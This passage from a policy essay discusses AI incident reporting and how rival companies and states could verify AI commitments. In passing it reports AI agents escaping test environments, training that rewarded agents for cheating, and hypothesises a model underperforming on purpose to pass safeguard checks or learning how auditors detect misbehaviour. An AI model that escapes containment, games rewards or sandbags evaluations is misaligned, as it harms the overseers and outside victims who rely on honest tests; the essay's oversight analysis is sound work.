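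**Safe harbours.** GovAI suggests pilot schemes to encourage early, candid reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, similarly proposes protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. Without such protection, a company can save money by staying silent. Suppose a violation carries a $1 million fine and the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering it. Staying silent has an expected cost of $100,000, while reporting costs $1 million. Waiving the fine for prompt reports makes reporting cheaper than silence.

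Fines are a small part of what a large developer risks, though. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on what the company told investigators, so other companies' lawyers will see a risk in talking to them. A safe harbour that covered only the $1 million fine would change few decisions, while one that blocked every lawsuit would leave victims without compensation and reward recklessness. A compromise could follow ASRS, whose protection excludes accidents and crimes. Companies could receive full protection from regulatory penalties for near misses. For incidents that harmed outsiders, they could receive a reduced penalty, but victims would remain free to sue. A company that lies or hides evidence should get neither form of protection, and the penalty for concealment has to be high enough to make staying silent riskier than reporting.

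IAPS also describes a bond for voluntary schemes, which developers would pay before joining and get back gradually as they took part in good faith. This would give a company a reason to keep reporting without limiting anyone's right to sue, but a company with much to hide could decline to join.

**Follow-up.** GovAI wants developers to plan how they will fix failures, and wants someone to check that they do. In aviation, the transportation secretary must respond within 90 days to the NTSB's recommendations to the department, and the board tracks whether each one leads to action. An AI authority could copy this at little expense. It should mark a recommendation as complete only after an outsider has repeated the failed test, because OpenAI's staff believed they had blocked the known escape routes before testing resumed on 7 July.

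### Getting the lesson to other developers

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found no concerted American effort to compile AI incidents and use them to improve safety policy. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other developers have since agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to or manipulation of frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found the details of the agreement's use unclear.

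The flaw in OpenAI's package server would fit the first category. It is less obvious where a developer would report that its training had rewarded agents for cheating. That lesson may be more useful to a competitor but is also closer to a trade secret. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) stresses getting actionable information to the right people in time. A private agreement can do that for its members but leaves out smaller developers, universities and most victims.

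Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* for stronger information-sharing requirements. They note that five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's. During that time, other developers had no public warning that the attack had started in a test environment, possibly one like their own. In October, after Anthropic's disclosures about the police tip and visa forms, the Trump administration told AI companies to notify those affected and fix such incidents. The Insider calls this an appeal in one place and an obligation in another, so its legal force is unclear.

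A warning to other developers can be short, but it should name the faulty component and version, explain how to check for the fault, and list signs that an agent has already exploited the fault. A full report with more on the causes can come later. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists further uses for such information, including testing whether safeguards work and helping insurers estimate risk.

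Future models may train on published investigation reports and learn how auditors spot misbehaviour, as a commenter on LessWrong pointed out. Aviation doesn't face this risk. Publishers can add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that marks a document for exclusion from training data, but nobody enforces the exclusion and some models have evidently trained on marked documents. Investigators could publish what happened and why, and give the exact detection methods only to people who run monitoring systems.

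## Verifying commitments between rival companies and states

Shared lessons help developers that want to be careful. Rivals who sign an agreement also need protection from a partner that intends to cheat.

### Evidence for someone who assumes bad faith

Evidence used to verify commitments between rivals has to persuade readers who don't trust the people who collected it. An American official can phone METR with questions about its account of Anthropic, but a Chinese official has little reason to believe an American nonprofit that depends on American developers for access. American officials would be just as wary of a Chinese institute's review of Moonshot AI.

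Showing a rival everything would settle most doubts, but it would reveal too much for any developer to accept. Sharing the weights would give the rival the model itself. A transcript of a successful attack shows that the model can carry it out, but also shows how to do it. Even a score on a hacking test is useful intelligence to another state.

Cryptography offers a partial solution. As Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and let the other verify the result without seeing the data. A developer might first publish a fingerprint of its model's weights, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. It would then run the agreed test on hardware that signs a record of which program ran on which weights. The rival would receive the score, the fingerprint and the signature. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua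 University in Beijing, Dong also argues for proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data, alongside third-party tests.

The hardware is only partly ready. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, already allows such proofs on a limited scale for less sensitive work. Extremely sensitive computations would need serious investment in data centre security. Sending an inspector instead doesn't help much, because without special tools a person can learn almost nothing about what a computer is computing.

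Each side also has to trust the chip that signs the record, and Beijing might reasonably doubt a signature from an American chip. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a design that uses equipment such as network taps to control how information moves in and out of the computers, so that the parties don't need chips they both trust.

A valid proof still does not show whether the test was any good, whether the model performed as well as it could, or whether the developer has a stronger model elsewhere.

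### An invented agreement

Suppose an American developer and a Chinese one, with their governments' support, make three promises. They will not release a model above a set capability level without agreed safeguards. They will run dangerous tests only in environments that meet an agreed standard. And they will tell each other within 72 hours if one of their AI agents gets into an outside system without permission.

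| Promise | Evidence of compliance | Possible inspector | What inspection could expose | A violation that could go unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards before release | Test scores tied to a fingerprint of the weights; attacks on the released model's safeguards | A mixed team, or a third country's AI institute | The model's hacking ability; the private test questions | The model underperforms on purpose |
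| Approved test environments | Signed settings for each run; directed escape attempts; network logs held by a third party | Assessors from a third country, on dates the developer doesn't choose | A network layout that would help an attacker; attacks the model invented | The developer runs the test on machines it never listed |
| Notice within 72 hours | Timed notices; monthly signed statements that there were no other incidents; victims' logs | A joint panel of technical staff | Unfixed flaws; weaknesses in monitoring | The victim never notices, or the developer delays its official "discovery" |

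The first promise resembles an example in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), in which states check that powerful models are widely deployed only after someone has evaluated the risks. This promise is the easiest of the three to check because a release is public. Inspectors can send questions to the released model and compare its answers with those of the tested copy. If the developer used a different model for 1% of answers, and the comparison always revealed the switch, inspectors who sent 299 random questions would have a 95% chance of catching at least one switched answer. The questions would have to look like ordinary customers' questions, or the developer could recognise them and answer with the tested model.

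The word "release" leaves a large gap, though. The promise would not have applied to the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It also would not apply to a model that a developer gave only to its country's intelligence service, unless the agreement counted this as a release.

Dangerous tests happen in private, so inspectors have to choose where to look. If a developer declares 40 test environments and one is below standard, inspectors who visit eight at random each quarter have a 20% chance of finding it in any one quarter and a 59% chance over a year. The agreement could also require every test result the developer relies on to come with a signed record of the environment the test ran in. That would make it harder to use results from a secret test, but the developer could still run one for its own information.

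The third promise depends most on honesty. Monthly statements wouldn't reveal a hidden incident, but a party hiding one would have to lie, and a victim or whistleblower could later expose the lie.

A state could also send AI agents to steal data and then notify the other government that they had escaped by accident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. A short notice can't show which has happened. Transcripts and training records might, but they are the records a developer would least want a rival to read. If both sides could agree on a neutral investigator, the investigator could read them and pass on only the conclusion.

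### The Safe AI Forum's paper

The most direct treatment of this problem by Chinese and Western researchers together is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the nonprofit Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. It draws lessons from past cooperation and considers how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. In the invented agreement, for example, "test safely" would have to become something like "no agent with its refusals turned off runs outside a listed environment".

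The paper discusses three complementary approaches to verification, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Broadly, an inspector's visit would be oversight-based, a cryptographic proof of a test result would be proof-based, and monitoring of chips or data centres would be infrastructure-based. Using them together makes sense because they fail in different ways. For example, inspectors can be misled, so it helps to have a proof that is hard to forge. But a proof establishes only the specific claim it was designed for, and an inspector can notice something nobody thought to measure.

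Shih and colleagues are cautious about how soon any of this could work. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that it will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry to find arrangements both countries would accept. They also want both countries to trust the research and development itself. This is sensible, because a device meant to remove suspicion would raise it if one side designed the device alone.

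### What nuclear agreements caught and missed

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors measure the material, check the accounts, and install seals and cameras. These measures verify that the declared material is still where the state says it is and that nobody has diverted it to weapons.

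Checking a declaration can also reveal that it is false. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. In Iraq, however, inspectors did not learn of a large secret enrichment programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, even though part of it was at Tuwaitha, a site where they had regularly checked the declared material. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol. States that accept it provide more information and give inspectors wider access, including to places where they can look for traces of undeclared work.

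AI developers could declare their data centres and test environments in a similar way. But while a count can show that plutonium is missing, counting models would not reveal that somebody had copied a model's weights, because the original would still be there.

The United States and China also have much less experience of being inspected than the comparison suggests. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, they choose which civilian sites to offer for safeguards, and their weapons programmes stay closed. *Local detours on a narrow path* still treats the IAEA's work with Chinese civil nuclear regulators as a useful precedent. That work is evidence that China can work with international inspectors, but not that it would admit them to a laboratory it considers vital to its security.

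The second precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in September 1986 after the Soviet Union failed to warn other countries about Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the radioactivity two days later, and the Soviet government confirmed the accident that evening. Under the convention, a state must promptly notify, directly or through the IAEA, the countries that an accident may affect. It must tell them when and where the accident happened, its likely cause, and what they need to know to judge the danger.

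The convention creates a duty to warn but doesn't provide inspectors to check compliance. It applies when a release may cross a border and matter for another country's safety, and the state itself makes that judgement first. States can choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so the duty to notify may not have applied.

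In 1986 and 2017, other countries could at least measure the fallout themselves. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer may leave evidence only in the victim's logs. An AI version of the convention would need a way to compare those logs with the developer's.

### Where the US–China channel stands

The United States and China announced an incident channel and a dialogue after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which agree except on the name. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November", and said the two countries had agreed to establish a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", to meet "in November", with a channel for "AI incidents".

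Neither text explained how the channel would work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, found no start date for the channel, no list of incidents that would justify using it, and no description of what each side would share. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

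*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first US-China AI dialogue in September, with the next planned for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed it as due that month. It is unclear whether it took place. Bessent had said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

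A government can send a warning through the channel only if it knows about the incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted by VOA, says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling the other country. The United States has state reporting laws but no federal requirement. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours.

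The channel's usefulness would depend on the threshold for using it. Triolo suggests one likely trigger would be an agent accessing websites or other online resources in either country without authorisation. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

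IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group supported by technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists. The group would be adapted from an existing forum in which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. The proposal includes consultation and review after an incident, which would matter most for verification because a hotline only passes on what one government chooses to tell the other.

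Past talks give some reason for doubt. In 2024, Chinese officials at a meeting in Switzerland treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese "naturally" see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap".

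In November 2026 Bessent said that President Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor it. The understanding may have political value, but it doesn't yet contain a claim an inspector could test.

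### Joint testing by national institutes

Governments that trust each other have already tested models together. In 2024 the American and British AI institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The same year, nine countries and the EU, but not China, formed an international network of institutes. Its first joint exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, a model anyone could download. The United States has reportedly asked for new models to be kept from British testers, which suggests that cooperation can be fragile even among allies.

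Rivals could also start most safely with an open-weight model. Two institutes could download the same model, run the same test separately and compare their scores. A large difference would reveal a problem with the method, and neither country would have exposed a secret model. This can't verify anyone's most advanced system, but it would give the two sides a tested method before they argue about a result with real consequences.

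The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that one of the most valuable results of US–China talks could be shared approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Institutes would still have to keep some test questions secret from each other, because questions about weapons could help an attacker.

### Models and training runs nobody has declared

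Evaluators can test only the models they have access to, a containment certificate covers only a known environment, and someone must be willing to report an incident. A developer could therefore follow every rule for its declared models while training a stronger one elsewhere.

Many proposals therefore start with computing power, since training a frontier model takes a large number of specialised chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training, restrict dangerous research, and verify compliance partly by tracking AI chips. This goes much further than the invented agreement, because it would limit which models developers may build.

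The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes four ways to check what declared computers are doing. Each has a weakness that a rival could exploit.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centre metering | Devices record limited signals, such as power use, to infer the type of work | An operator could disguise one type of work as another |
| Chip mechanisms | Secure parts of the chip support claims about its use | The rival has to trust the chip |
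| Spot checks | An automatic system re-runs a small share of the work and compares the results | Work missing from the log escapes the check |
| AI inspectors | A trusted AI reads private records, gives a minimal answer and has its memory wiped | Both sides have to trust the AI |

If inspectors re-run a random 1% of a data centre's jobs, and a re-run always exposes a disguised job, they have a 99% chance of catching at least one job from a forbidden training run disguised as 500 ordinary ones. These checks cannot detect a run that the developer has moved to an undeclared building.

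False alarms could also wreck an agreement. The parties would need a private way to resolve alarms before either made a public accusation.

None of these technologies is mature. The Institute for Progress says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. It recommends a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to set goals, pay for research and build a fully verifiable pilot data centre. It also recommends giving researchers shared hardware for experiments, since an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, and having two federal research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run their own programmes.

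Its most useful proposal is a contest in which teams, which could include national AI institutes, would each get a small computing cluster and sign mock agreements about how to use it. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught, and to teams that proved another had broken one. This would test verification tools against people with a reason to defeat them before any government relied on the tools.

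Finding undeclared data centres is mainly a job for intelligence agencies. The institute wants American agencies to look for large concentrations of computing power using satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, human sources and information about chip supply chains. Private companies have no comparable means, so a developer that suspects a competitor would depend on its government or on whistleblowers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as one of its mechanisms because employees can credibly support or contradict what their employer says. This protection would be weakest in secret state projects, where an employee who spoke out could face prison.

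Even a complete map of one country's data centres would miss computers its developers rent abroad. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand through a cloud service. A developer can also use fewer chips by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or skip training altogether by stealing finished weights.

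The institute wants Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. It also recommends tighter export controls and more spying on Chinese AI companies, arguing that a larger American lead would provide leverage and time to manage risks. Beijing could see these proposals together as the trap Sullivan described. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

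Export controls could help or hinder chip tracking. The institute believes tighter controls on chipmaking equipment would leave nearly all production with American chipmakers, whose sales records could then be used to build a registry. But Bessent, quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, says China is trying to build its own chip industry, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. Chips made there would not appear in American sales records, so inspectors would have to find them some other way.
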